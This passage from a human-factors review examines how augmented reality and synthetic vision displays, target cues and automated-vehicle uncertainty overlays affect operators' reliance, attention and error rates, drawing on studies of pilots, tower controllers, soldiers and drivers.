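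Adding a live infrared sensor did little to help the pilots see the two vehicles, although both were visible in its images. On the head-up display, the image was coarse and the guidance symbols largely covered the vehicles. The side screen showed them more clearly, but below 200 feet the pilot beside it was looking ahead about 90% of the time, as the crew's procedures required.

Some pilots also relied on the infrared image further than the rules allowed. In 48 approaches, pilots could see the runway in infrared but not with their own eyes at 100 feet, where the rules required them to climb away. In six of these approaches, they landed anyway. The infrared image was correct, so they were not accepting wrong information.

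A detailed background can also make changes in the instruments harder to spot. McDermott Ealding and Stedmon (2018), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, tested pilots with the flicker method, which typically alternates two versions of a picture, with a blank between them, until the viewer finds the difference. With synthetic vision behind the instruments, pilots were typically seven seconds slower to detect a change than with a conventional display, and they made more errors. First officers were faster and more accurate than captains. The pilots were searching images rather than flying, so the seven-second difference indicates how much harder the search became and does not show how late a pilot would react in flight.

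In flight, pilots might make up for this by checking the instruments more often. In *Pilot Performance and Eye Movement Activity with Varying Levels of Display Integration* (Stark, 2004), however, 16 commercial pilots flying approaches in a fixed-base simulator looked at the altimeter and the glideslope indicator less often with synthetic vision. Synthetic vision helped them stay on the path when workload was low, but less clearly when it was high.

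Stark found few differences in eye movements and takes this as a sign that synthetic vision should not interfere with reading the instruments. But pilots can also use the altimeter and the glideslope indicator to detect errors in the computed picture. If they look at these instruments less because the picture seems to give the same information, they check the picture less often.

### Control towers

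Airport tower controllers work mainly by looking out of the window. In fog they depend more on radar screens, which draw their eyes away from what is still visible outside. The European RETINA project moved some of the screen information into the window view by labelling aircraft and displaying the weather.

In *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of an augmented reality based interface*, Bagassi, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2020) tested the interface with three controllers in a simulated Bologna control tower. The controllers completed 30 runs in three visibility conditions, some with a see-through headset and some with simulated AR windows. AR increased their head-up time and had positive effects on workload and awareness. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, these benefits were more evident in low visibility. With only three controllers, one person's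 preferences could strongly affect the ratings.

A successor project gave less favourable results. In *Virtual/augmented reality-based human–machine interface and interaction modes in airport control towers*, Bagassi, Corsi and colleagues (2024) tested ten controllers in pairs, with one handling the taxiways and the other the runway. Simulated visibility gradually worsened during one 40-minute exercise, which controllers did either with ordinary screens alone or with a HoloLens 2 headset as well. The headset showed aircraft labels and, as visibility fell, outlines of the runway and taxiways.

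| Measure | Ground controllers, screens only | Ground controllers, with AR | Runway controllers, screens only | Runway controllers, with AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time head-up | 39% | 82% | 43% | 74% |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness (higher is better) | 10.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

Ground controllers spent twice as much time head-up but felt less aware and felt their workload was higher. They said that labels sometimes overlapped and covered the scene. Head-up time is therefore a poor measure of awareness, because a controller facing the window may be reading a label instead of watching the aircraft behind it.

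In another exercise, a vehicle entered an occupied runway without permission. Runway controllers reacted in an average of 14 seconds without AR and 9 seconds with it, a reduction of about 36%, although the paper's discussion gives almost 65%. The AR version turned the aircraft's label red and also sounded a directional alarm, so the sound may have contributed as much as the graphics to the faster reaction.

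In *Attention Guidance for Tower ATC Using Augmented Reality Devices*, Teutsch, Bos and colleagues had two controllers in a simulated Amsterdam Schiphol tower use a HoloLens 2 that directed their attention to emergencies. The controllers said afterwards that the headset had improved their workload and awareness, but their ratings after each run showed no significant difference. The labels followed the aircraft exactly because the simulator supplied every position. Teutsch and colleagues expect less exact tracking in a real tower, where a label could drift away from its aircraft.

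The evidence that AR makes tower controllers overconfident is weaker than later accounts suggest. Bagassi and colleagues (2024) say that an earlier simulation found better performance and overconfidence, partly because of AR. In that study, *Assessment of Risks and Benefits of ContextAdaptive Augmented Reality* (Gürlük, Gluchshenko and colleagues, 2018), six controllers worked through a storyboard of an AR system in a tower simulator and rated its likely benefits and risks. They rated over-trust and complacency as the greatest risks. These ratings reflect experienced controllers' concerns and don't measure how often controllers accept wrong information.

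Missing labels create much the same problem as missing obstacles. Jakobi, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting ADS-B Labels in a Conventional and in a Remote Virtual Tower*, tested labels based on the GPS positions that aircraft broadcast. Some small aircraft don't broadcast, so they have no label. The reported positions can also be inaccurate. Ten controllers and flight information officers watched recorded traffic in a virtual reality headset and tried the labels in a HoloLens. All ten wanted the labels, even though the researchers had told them that unlabelled aircraft might be overlooked.

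Participants said they had a better overview of the traffic with the labels, but there were concerns that missing labels could give a controller a false picture. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone overlooked an unlabelled aircraft. When participants chose what a label should show, all ten wanted the aircraft's call sign, but only two or three wanted the source of the signal, which would help them judge how far to trust the aircraft's position.

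## Augmented reality cues that mark targets, and what happens when they are wrong

A tower label adds detail about an aircraft that the controller can usually see already. A target cue, such as an arrow towards a half-hidden vehicle or a box around it, also guides where the operator looks. The operator finds the marked object sooner, but may accept it as the target just because it is marked, and may overlook other objects because they are not.

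### How a cue shortens a search

Without help, a searcher checks objects one after another until one of them proves to be the target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model to predict how long this takes:

search time = a + nT/2.

Here n is the number of objects that are not the target, T is the time to inspect and dismiss one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The model divides by 2 because the searcher finds the target, on average, after checking half the objects. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T.

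The values come from an earlier experiment. *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 24 people who sat in a real room wearing a HoloLens 2 headset and looked for one of 32 small models made of toy blocks. They took 10.2 seconds on average without a cue, and 4.9 seconds with an AR arrow that kept pointing at the target as they turned their heads. These times give a T of about a third of a second and an a of about 4.6 seconds. With 100 objects in the room, the model would predict about 21 seconds without a cue and about 5 with the arrow.

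With the arrow, nearly all the remaining search time is *a*, which includes checking that the marked object is the target. A perfect cue can't shorten that check, but a searcher in a hurry can skip it. The cues in this experiment were always right, so skipping the check caused no errors, and Warden and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have followed the cues blindly.

Two other cues stayed at a fixed place on the display. A minimap that highlighted the target's position brought the average down to 6.7 seconds, but people had to translate its view from above into the view in front of them. A picture of the target showed what to look for but not where, and people using it took 9.2 seconds. Error rates were 18.8% without a cue and 7.3% with the arrow.

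People were also faster when the cue was in the centre of the view than when it was about 15 degrees lower (6.5 seconds against 7.3). A central cue requires less eye movement but overlays the scene. Only the picture showed a significant benefit from the central position, although the paper's discussion attributes the benefit to the arrow. The minimap, the most cluttered of the three cues, showed no benefit.

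### Attentional tunnelling

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain. Cues marked some of the targets and were either 100% or 75% reliable. The cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. An earlier account of the work, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), adds that the unexpected targets appeared with a cued object. People noticed the unexpected targets more often when the cues were partly reliable.

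Operators who know that a cue may be wrong have a reason to examine the scene around it, and may then see things the cue does not mark. But the less reliable cues also helped less with expected targets, so designers would do better to keep cues accurate and find another way to prevent tunnelling.

The researchers also varied how realistic the terrain looked. Greater realism made people rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable, but it did not directly change their trust in the display. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. Operators may therefore rely on a cue because they can't see the targets well enough without it, regardless of how much they trust it.

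Graphics can also block the view. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. When the display showed little else, people found marked targets better with the helmet display, even when the cue was imprecise, because they looked back and forth less. It did not help them find unmarked targets. When the helmet display also showed irrelevant information, people found targets less well than with the handheld display. Fainter graphics could reduce this obstruction, but not necessarily the tunnelling.

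More recent evidence for tunnelling is weaker. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three experiments, one on a wide desktop screen, one with an AR headset and one in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, which a cue might mark, and for a rarer, more important target that was never marked. Across the experiments, the cues produced only a trend towards missing the important target. Participants were also looking for that target, which may have protected them, whereas an operator focused on a marked vehicle may not be looking for anything else.

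Warden also tested pairs of cues, one showing the target's general direction and the other its exact location. Using both cues helped most with the AR headset, whose narrow display often left the target out of view, but it also made people slightly more likely to follow wrong cues.

### When the arrow marks a lookalike

The second headset experiment by Warden and colleagues included wrong cues. Fifty-six students wore a HoloLens 2 and searched a room containing 48 block models for one whose picture they had just studied for up to five seconds. The cue was always right for half the students, and wrong for the other half in two of the 12 trials with each type of cue. Students in the second group were told in the instructions that the cues might not be reliable. When the cue was wrong, the target was not in the room, and the cue led to a lookalike that differed from the target in two features,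 such as colour and shape. Students were then supposed to select a blue block that meant "not present".

| Cue | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow pointing at the object | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

Students with no cue were correct 65% of the time. A wrong minimap misled students about as often as a wrong arrow. (The paper also says that students with the picture correctly chose "not present" 57% of the time, but 57% is the error rate implied by the 43% accuracy.)

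Students probably didn't make all the errors by accepting cues blindly. With the arrow, they had to compare the marked object with their memory of the target, and some may have checked the object and still mistaken it for the target. The picture stayed in view, so students could compare it with the object feature by feature. That took time, and students with the picture were slower than those with no cue. Students also took longer when a cue of any type was wrong, which suggests that some had doubts.

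The arrow's overall usefulness depends on how often it is right. The percentages correct below assume that students respond to right and wrong cues as in the table, however reliable the cue is.

| Reliability of the cue | Arrow | Picture of the target | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 78% | 65% |
| 83% | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| 50% | 51% | 62% | 65% |

On these figures, the arrow is more accurate than the picture only if it is right more than about 77% of the time, and worse than no cue below about 68%. The lower rows are probably too pessimistic, because Yeh and Wickens found that people rely less on a cue that often fails. The table also counts all mistakes equally, but an operator who would fire at the marked object needs a much more reliable arrow than one who would only take a closer look.

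### False marks do more damage than missing ones

A detector can mark the wrong things or leave targets unmarked. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared these two errors in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, which was funded by the US Army. The participants, 140 students and online workers, viewed still pictures of grassland on ordinary computer screens and had to click on every tank. Tank icons floated over some of the objects. For one group, the simulated AR system's only mistake was to leave tanks unmarked. For the other, it marked every tank but also put tank icons over houses. Reliability varied from 25% to 100%.

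When icons left some tanks unmarked, people searched for longer, found those tanks themselves, and were never less accurate than they were without icons. False marks did far more harm. People shown false marks were over four times as likely as the others to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't one. Even a fairly small share of false marks made them miss more tanks than they did with no icons.

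That result is odd, because clicking on every icon would have found every tank. As false marks became more common, people accepted more of them and also passed over more of the correct ones. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell correct marks from false ones, fell. They also spent less time on each picture, and Monfort and colleagues suggest that the participants gave up. The participants were students working for course credit and online workers earning three dollars, who may give up sooner than soldiers in danger.

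The design may also exaggerate the difference. Each set of pictures contained 36 objects counted as "targets", but in the false-mark group some of these were houses. At 25% reliability, that group's pictures contained nine tanks and 27 marked houses, while the other group's contained 36 tanks, nine of them marked. People tend to search less thoroughly when targets are rare, so the false-mark group may have missed some tanks because there were so few to find.

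Both groups rated their trust in the system about the same, so no one could have told from the ratings which system was doing more harm. This matters if soldiers can adjust the detector themselves, because a soldier who fears missing an enemy will want a sensitive setting that marks anything suspicious. Monfort and colleagues warn that such a setting could produce so many false marks that the soldier misses more real threats, and they recommend limits on the adjustment, training, or both.

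False marks were most harmful on distant objects, which people could not easily check by eye. Monfort and colleagues therefore suggest that if a detector is unreliable at long range, it should mark only nearby targets and leave the distant ones to the soldier.

### Cues that point slightly to one side

A cue can also identify the right target but appear in the wrong place, because of an error in the headset's tracking or the reported position. As with a heading error in synthetic vision, the same angular error puts the cue further from the target at longer range. An error of 3 degrees moves the cue about 5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and about 26 metres at 500. In a row of people standing a metre apart, even the smaller error would put the cue five people away from the target.

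*Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) measured how misplaced markers affect search time. Twenty-nine soldiers turned a simulated infrared camera, shown on a monitor, to find the one person with a rifle in a wide arc of unarmed people. A marker appeared above the target or 1, 3 or 5 degrees to the side. The table gives the average time saved compared with searching without a marker and, in brackets, the time lost compared with a correctly placed marker.

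| Error in the marker | Close targets | Intermediate targets | Distant targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 4.3 s (0.2 s) | 13.4 s (0.6 s) | 18.1 s (3.1 s) |
| 3° | 3.9 s (0.5 s) | 11.9 s (2.1 s) | 13.4 s (7.9 s) |
| 5° | 4.2 s (0.3 s) | 10.6 s (3.4 s) | 12.9 s (8.4 s) |

Even the least accurate marker was better than none at every distance, because it turned the soldier towards the right part of the arc. At long range, though, a 3-degree error reduced the time saved by more than a third compared with a perfect marker. A 1-degree error did much less harm, possibly because the zoomed picture was 2.7 degrees wide. A soldier who zoomed in on a marker 1 degree off would still have the target in view, while one who followed a marker 3 degrees off would have to search again.

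Crowding made the task harder. When people stood half a metre apart at long range, soldiers without a marker found the target within the 60-second limit 39% of the time, compared with 93% when people were 20 metres apart. Accurate markers and those 1 degree off saved more time in dense crowds than in sparse ones. Markers with larger errors did not clearly save more time in dense crowds.

An earlier version with 18 soldiers produced a similar pattern. In *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019) found that a marker 4 degrees off still saved 23 seconds on distant targets, though it was 8 seconds slower than a perfect one. In a pilot study with a smaller search area, where a rough direction rules out less, a 4-degree error at long range had left soldiers little better off than with no marker.

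These results seem to contradict Monfort and colleagues' advice about distant targets, but the cues failed in different ways. The camera task always had exactly one armed person, somewhere near the marker, and nobody else held anything that looked like a weapon. When soldiers chose someone in time, they were almost always right, so a misplaced marker delayed them by seconds but did not lead them to accept the wrong person. In a real crowd, a marker that has slipped onto a man carrying a shovel could both delay soldiers and lead them to choose him.

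### Ways to draw doubt on a cue

Showing how uncertain each cue is could help the operator decide which ones to check. Designers can do this by making the marker fainter, smaller or blurred, adding a number or a bar, or marking several candidate targets instead of one. All of these also change how much of the scene the operator can see.

In *Uncertain Pointer*, Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues (2026) collected 220 techniques from 120 earlier papers and built 25 marker designs from them. They tested the designs in two online studies using mock-up AR videos on ordinary screens. The markers showed the system's estimate of which of three to five objects the user meant. In the second study, 40 people counted the marked objects, then clicked on the ones with the highest and lowest confidence.

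| Confidence shown by | Ease of reading the confidence | Visibility of the object |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage | Best | Poor |
| Size of the marker | Second | Poor |
| Colour of the marker | Third | Second |
| Opacity of the marker | Worst | Best |

The designs that showed confidence most clearly also hid the most of the view. Some participants who found the percentages easy to read still preferred colours because they covered less. Kunze and colleagues found that opacity worked better than size for driving displays. Tsai and colleagues suggest this was because those graphics covered broad stretches of road, where differences in opacity are easier to see.

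Opacity has a further drawback for an operator who needs to check doubtful cases. With faint markers, people made the most mistakes in counting objects and in finding the one with the lowest confidence. Their accuracy in finding the object with the highest confidence did not differ clearly between designs. If low confidence makes a marker faint, the operator is most likely to overlook the markers that most need checking.

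Of the three marker positions tested for showing degrees of confidence, a marker beside the object worked best and an outline around it worked worst, probably because a thin line leaves little room for visible differences. The outline was the favourite, however, when the system marked a single target. Filling the whole object with colour hid so much that Tsai and colleagues dropped that option after the first study.

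They left out designs that blur the less likely objects. Blur is an intuitive sign of doubt, but if the system guesses wrong, the blur hides the object the user wants. Blur would also be hard to produce on an optical see-through headset, which can only add light.

Marking several candidates at least shows the operator that the system has not identified a single target. In the first study, 60 participants could tell candidates apart more easily when each had its own colour, but counted them faster and more accurately when all had the same colour. More marks also add clutter, especially when the objects are close together. Neither study tested reliance, because participants only read the markers and never had to decide whether the system was right.

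A soft glow could replace the hard-edged box. It might attract less attention and could vary with confidence, and it had helped people search still images in earlier work. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested it in a moving scene. Forty soldiers wore a virtual reality headset that simulated an AR view of a street. A figure in camouflage walked towards them, and they decided from the pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In different blocks, the approaching figure had a yellow box, a yellow glow or no mark. The box and the glow also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

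Neither mark had a clear effect on errors or on how soon soldiers first looked at the figure. This isn't surprising, since the marks did not show whether the figure was a friend, and the figure always came from one of four places. The soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians in the windows and showed no clear sign of tunnelling. But a civilian appeared in about four trials out of five and kept moving, so soldiers had good reason to expect one, whereas Yeh and Wickens had tested unexpected targets.

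There was one hint that the glow might make tunnelling worse. Soldiers with the glow reported 81% of civilians who appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, against 90% of those who appeared at a set time. Soldiers also rated the glow more frustrating than no mark, at 45 against 36 out of 100, and several said it made their eyes uncomfortable. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and it may have seemed to flicker. A smoother glow might do better. This glow did not show confidence, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether one that did would help.

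### A threat estimate above the box

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) used the same street but added an aid that estimated the chance that the figure was an enemy. Thirty-six soldiers took part, again in a virtual reality headset that simulated AR, and the analysis covered 29 of them. One display had only a box around the figure. Another added a bar above the box, which was three quarters full when the estimate was 75%. The third replaced the bar with a row of ten dots, eight of them filled at 75%, because people often understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage.

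The estimate changed ten times a second, becoming more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached. A reading that jumps between 40% and 90% indicates more doubt than one that stays near 70%, but a soldier has to watch for a moment to see the difference. A soldier who glances only once sees a single value that looks exact.

Each figure wore a friendly pattern, an enemy pattern or a mixture of the two, and started 50 or 75 metres away. The soldiers were wrong more often when the figure started farther away (40% at 75 metres, 30% at 50) and when the pattern was mixed. There was little evidence that the type of display affected errors overall.

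For figures with a pure pattern, Gardony and colleagues found what they call a conservative bias. Soldiers answered "enemy" less often than "friendly", and their "enemy" answers were less often wrong. The researchers attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. For figures that started farther away, they report that the bias remained with the plain box but disappeared with the bar and the dots. They conclude that soldiers trust the aid more when they can't see the target well.

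The error rates behind that conclusion are less reassuring. The table shows how often each answer was wrong for figures with a pure pattern.

| Display | "Enemy" wrong, near start | "Friendly" wrong, near start | "Enemy" wrong, far start | "Friendly" wrong, far start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

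At the far starting distance, the bias disappeared because "enemy" answers became less accurate, while "friendly" answers hardly changed. With the plain box, about 18 of every 100 figures that soldiers called enemies were friends, compared with about 39 with the bar and 33 with the dots. In this task, calling a friend an enemy represents shooting at a friend. The researchers suggest that the soldiers trusted the aid more at a distance, but if so, that trust did not improve their decisions.

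The increase is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 6% to 34% for the box and from 20% to 47% for the dots, so the two overlap considerably. For the bar, the paper prints an interval of 1% to 22%, which does not contain the estimate of 39%. The interval is probably the misprint, because the paper also gives the difference between "enemy" and "friendly" errors with the bar as zero, which fits 39% for both. The evidence for the bias with the plain box at the far start is also uncertain, since the interval for that difference just includes zero. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display, but did not report a direct test of whether "enemy" answers were worse with the bar or dots than with the box.

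Haste may have contributed to the errors. The researchers had added a points score and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first, and soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in the 2022 experiment. Many must have decided while the figure was still far off and the estimate was least accurate. A coding error had delayed the recorded times for the far start by a varying amount, about a second, so the researchers dropped response times from the analysis and could not check whether the bar and dots changed how quickly soldiers answered. They also did not compare the soldiers' answers with what the aid was showing at that moment, so the errors could have come from following a wrong estimate or misreading a right one.

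## Showing what an automated vehicle sees, predicts and plans

A soldier with a threat estimate has one figure to judge, whereas an automated car makes such estimates about every road user around it and acts on them without human approval. An AR windshield could show occupants which road users the car has detected, what it predicts they will do and where it plans to go.

The value of displaying this information depends on whether the viewer is a driver or a passenger. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do something else but must take over when alerted. A driver who keeps reading when the car is about to fail is over-relying on it. Everyone in a fully automated car is a passenger, and a passenger who cannot brake or steer does not have to decide whether to take over. Most studies of AR windshields asked participants to imagine being passengers while watching a video at home,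 so the studies measured trust, not reliance.

### Three things a windshield can show

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) describes a display based on the steps a car's software follows, which are to detect objects, predict what they will do and then plan a path. The display coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signposts yellow. A circle above each pedestrian marked that person's predicted action as crossing, staying on the pavement or unknown. Arrows on the road showed where other vehicles were predicted to go, shading from blue for confident predictions to pink for uncertain ones. Similar arrows showed the car's own planned path.

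Suppose the car approaches a crossing where a woman is waiting. If the display does not show her in red, the car may have missed her. If she is red but the circle still shows her staying put as she steps into the road, the prediction is wrong. If the detection and prediction are both right but the arrows show the car continuing straight on at full speed, the plan is wrong.

| Display | SAT level | Error it can reveal | What it adds to the view |
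|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 2 (a reason for the plan) | A road user missed or misidentified | Colour on things already in view |
| Predicted paths | 3, and also 2 when the plan depends on them | A wrong expectation | A new symbol or trail for each road user |
| The car's own path | 1 | A plan that doesn't suit the road | One trail |

The SAT scheme starts with the plan and then gives the reasons for it, whereas the software starts with the objects. A windshield that only highlights objects therefore shows reasons but not what the car will do. Papers also use different labels. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) uses Endsley's levels of the viewer's own awareness, in which noticing objects is level 1.

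As a street gets busier, predictions add clutter faster than highlights or the car's own path do. On a street with eight pedestrians and six other vehicles, highlighting colours 14 objects but covers nothing beyond their outlines. Predictions add eight circles and six trails, mostly over parts of the road that were clear. The car's own path adds a single trail, however busy the street is. Ratings from the 216 people in the 2022 study fit this pattern. When asked on a 7-point scale whether the display showed too much, they averaged 4.16 with predictions and 2.53 without. Neither the highlights nor the car's own path had a clear effect on these ratings.

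Showing how uncertain a prediction is could add far more to the display. In the 2023 study, the software predicted six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds and gave each path a probability. Drawing them all would have put 36 trails on the street in the example, so Colley and colleagues drew only the most likely path for each vehicle. If a van's three most likely paths had probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the display would show only the first, which would have a 60% chance of being wrong. Colour can show that the path is uncertain, but not where else the van might go.

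### Drivers who have to take over

Kunze and colleagues tested a dashboard display of the car's uncertainty with drivers who had to act. The display was in the instrument cluster, so it was not AR. Thirty-four people sat in a mock-up Land Rover facing three projection screens while the simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. They did a visual search task on a tablet while the fog varied between four levels, with visibility ranging from about 1,000 metres down to 91.

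Half the drivers also had a stylised heartbeat on the dashboard, with the rate shown as a number. It beat 50 times a minute in the clearest conditions and 140 in the thickest fog, with two rates in between, and the screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, the car alerted the driver to take over, with a stopped vehicle 7 seconds ahead and another vehicle passing on the right.

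At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 metres in 7 seconds, well beyond the 91 metres that drivers could see. A driver who kept the same speed would have seen the stopped vehicle only for the last three seconds. Drivers first steered, braked or accelerated after 2.1 seconds with the heartbeat and 2.4 seconds without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Both groups were therefore reacting to the request, because the vehicle was not yet in view. The groups differed more in what they did next.

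| Measure | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 49% | 68% |
| Rated effort (of 7) | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a longer minimum means a wider safety margin. All four differences were statistically significant. The awareness questions came from a SAGAT test midway through the drive, in similar traffic but without the stopped vehicle.

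With the heartbeat, drivers' trust rose by about 16 percentage points for each step towards clearer air, compared with less than one point without it. In Lee and See's terms, the heartbeat improved the resolution of trust. The car failed only once, which is too few to measure a failure rate at each level of fog, so it is harder to say whether the heartbeat also improved calibration.

Of the six workload ratings, only effort rose significantly. Drivers disliked having to keep checking for changes. Before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat and completed fewer search tasks than the other group, even when the air was clear. Kunze and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people who monitor an uncertainty display for a long time start to miss changes in it.

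The heartbeat display showed drivers something they could have seen by looking up. It may have helped mainly because the red flash drew their eyes from the tablet when the fog thickened. If so, a simple alert might have worked as well with less effort, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. A continuous display should be more useful when the cause of the uncertainty is hard to see, such as a dirty sensor.

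The test also favoured the display because the car failed when its stated uncertainty was highest. If the car had missed a stopped lorry in clear weather, the heartbeat would have been at its calmest, and drivers who had learned to rely on it would have had less reason to look up.

Two earlier driving studies also found that drivers took over better when the dashboard showed a sign of uncertainty. Beller and colleagues used a doubtful face, and Helldin and colleagues used up to seven bars. Colley and colleagues (2022) note that trust rose with the face and fell with the bars. Better takeovers therefore did not always come with higher trust.

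### Colour, flashing and fading as signs of doubt

AR could display an automated car's uncertainty over the driver's view of the road instead of on the dashboard. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, designed an overlay along the lane to show uncertainty in the car's steering, and a set of bars ahead to show uncertainty in its braking and acceleration. Separate displays could help a driver doubt the steering without also doubting the brakes.

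The researchers compared 11 ways of encoding uncertainty, including colour, size, position, blur, opacity and flashing. Forty-six people looked at driving scenes on a desktop monitor, each seeing only one of the two overlays. For each encoding, participants put three versions in order of urgency and then rated from 0 to 100 how well the encoding suited the purpose. They did not rank the 11 encodings against one another.

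The sorting score in the table is the average share of pairs that people put in the more common order, so 1.00 means everyone agreed.

| Encoding | Sorting score, steering | Sorting score, braking | Rating, steering | Rating, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 83 | 79 |
| Opacity | 0.91 | 0.87 | 68 | 59 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 66 | 59 |
| Saturation (strength of colour) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 65 | 58 |

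Hue ranked first on both measures, though it tied with saturation for sorting in the steering group. Grain, the coarseness of a pattern, was among the weakest. In the braking group it scored 0.52, close to the score expected from random sorting.

The task was framed in terms of urgency because people in pilot tests had struggled with the terms "uncertainty" and "reliability". This framing changed the meaning of some encodings. Mapmakers often use blurred edges or weak colours for uncertain data, but in the driving scene people tended to see sharp edges and strong colours as more urgent. This suggests a way to avoid a problem that Tsai and colleagues found, which was that fading doubtful target markers made them easy to overlook. If the display shows how much the driver needs to look, the doubtful cases should be the boldest. But an operator may take a bold marker to mean high certainty.

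Participants saw all three levels side by side, whereas a driver sees one at a time and has to judge from memory whether a purple is nearer to blue or to red. Sunlight and the colour of the road would also change how the overlay looks on a real windshield. Kunze and colleagues left testing in a driving simulator for later work.

That test apparently did not include a takeover. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, describe a later study by Kunze's group that added a light strip and a vibrating seat, which let drivers pay more attention to the road. They cite the AR design only for the sorting task, as do three later papers from Colley's group. The evidence for better takeovers therefore comes from dashboard displays rather than coloured overlays, for which the evidence comes from a picture-sorting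 task.

Any information on the windshield can also distract drivers. Kunze and colleagues (2018) cite research in which drivers focused on head-up content instead of the road when the content was not tied to the scene. They performed worse, although they preferred it to a dashboard display. Colley and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that drivers controlled position and speed better with head-up displays than with dashboard ones. These findings are compatible, because a driver can hold the lane well while reading a graphic and still miss a child at the kerb. Conformal graphics are supposed to reduce this attentional tunnelling, but a sorting task cannot test whether they do.

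### Passengers who rate what they see

In all the AR studies by Colley's group, participants could not brake or steer. The 2021 paper on highlighting reports two online studies. In the first, 32 people watched 50-second clips of a simulated ride, with road users highlighted either on the windshield or on a tablet in the dashboard. The software coloured every object without error. Trust was higher and mental workload lower with the windshield than with the tablet.

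In the second study, 41 people watched real city traffic for over three and a half minutes, once without highlights and once with highlights from a working neural network. The highlights sometimes flickered because the network lost and regained objects, and Colley and colleagues (2021) deliberately kept the flicker to show the software's uncertainty. With highlights, self-rated situation awareness rose from 16.6 to 21.0 on the SART questionnaire, and mental workload did not change significantly. Trust was nearly the same without highlights (3.31) as with them (3.32).

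On average, people rated the car's ability to recognise road users more highly with the highlights, even though they now saw the software make mistakes. They may have been impressed by how much it recognised, or paid little attention to what it missed. One participant, though, reported having trusted the car more before seeing how poor its recognition was.

When the software misses an object completely, the only sign on this display is that the object stays uncoloured, which is easy to overlook. A passenger has to notice an uncoloured pedestrian among the red ones, just as controllers have to notice an aircraft that has no label. Flicker is more noticeable, but it appears only when the software detects the object some of the time.

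In a study by Colley and colleagues (2022), each participant watched one of eight versions of a drive through a busy city, covering every combination of highlights, predictions and the car's own path. One neural network supplied the highlights and another judged the pedestrians' intentions, but the researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand. Predictions raised mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 out of 20. The researchers suggest that people were comparing the car's predictions with their own, which takes effort but is what a careful supervisor should do.

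People who saw predictions also rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower, at an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 among those who saw no predictions. They rated its steering lower too, though the drive was identical in every version. Showing the car's own path reduced trust from 3.5 to 3.1 out of 5.

The researchers take the higher ratings without a display as a sign of overtrust. That is possible, but they did not compare the ratings with how often the software was right. People who saw the car's own path also gave it lower marks for recognising signposts, even though the path gives no information about that ability. Lee and See would call this spread of doubt low functional specificity. A display meant to show where the car is weak may instead make the car seem less capable overall.

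Showing the predictions raised both clutter and workload, and showing the car's own path lowered trust. The paper's discussion nevertheless states that the extra clutter did not significantly raise mental workload or lower trust, and it suggests showing all three layers together.

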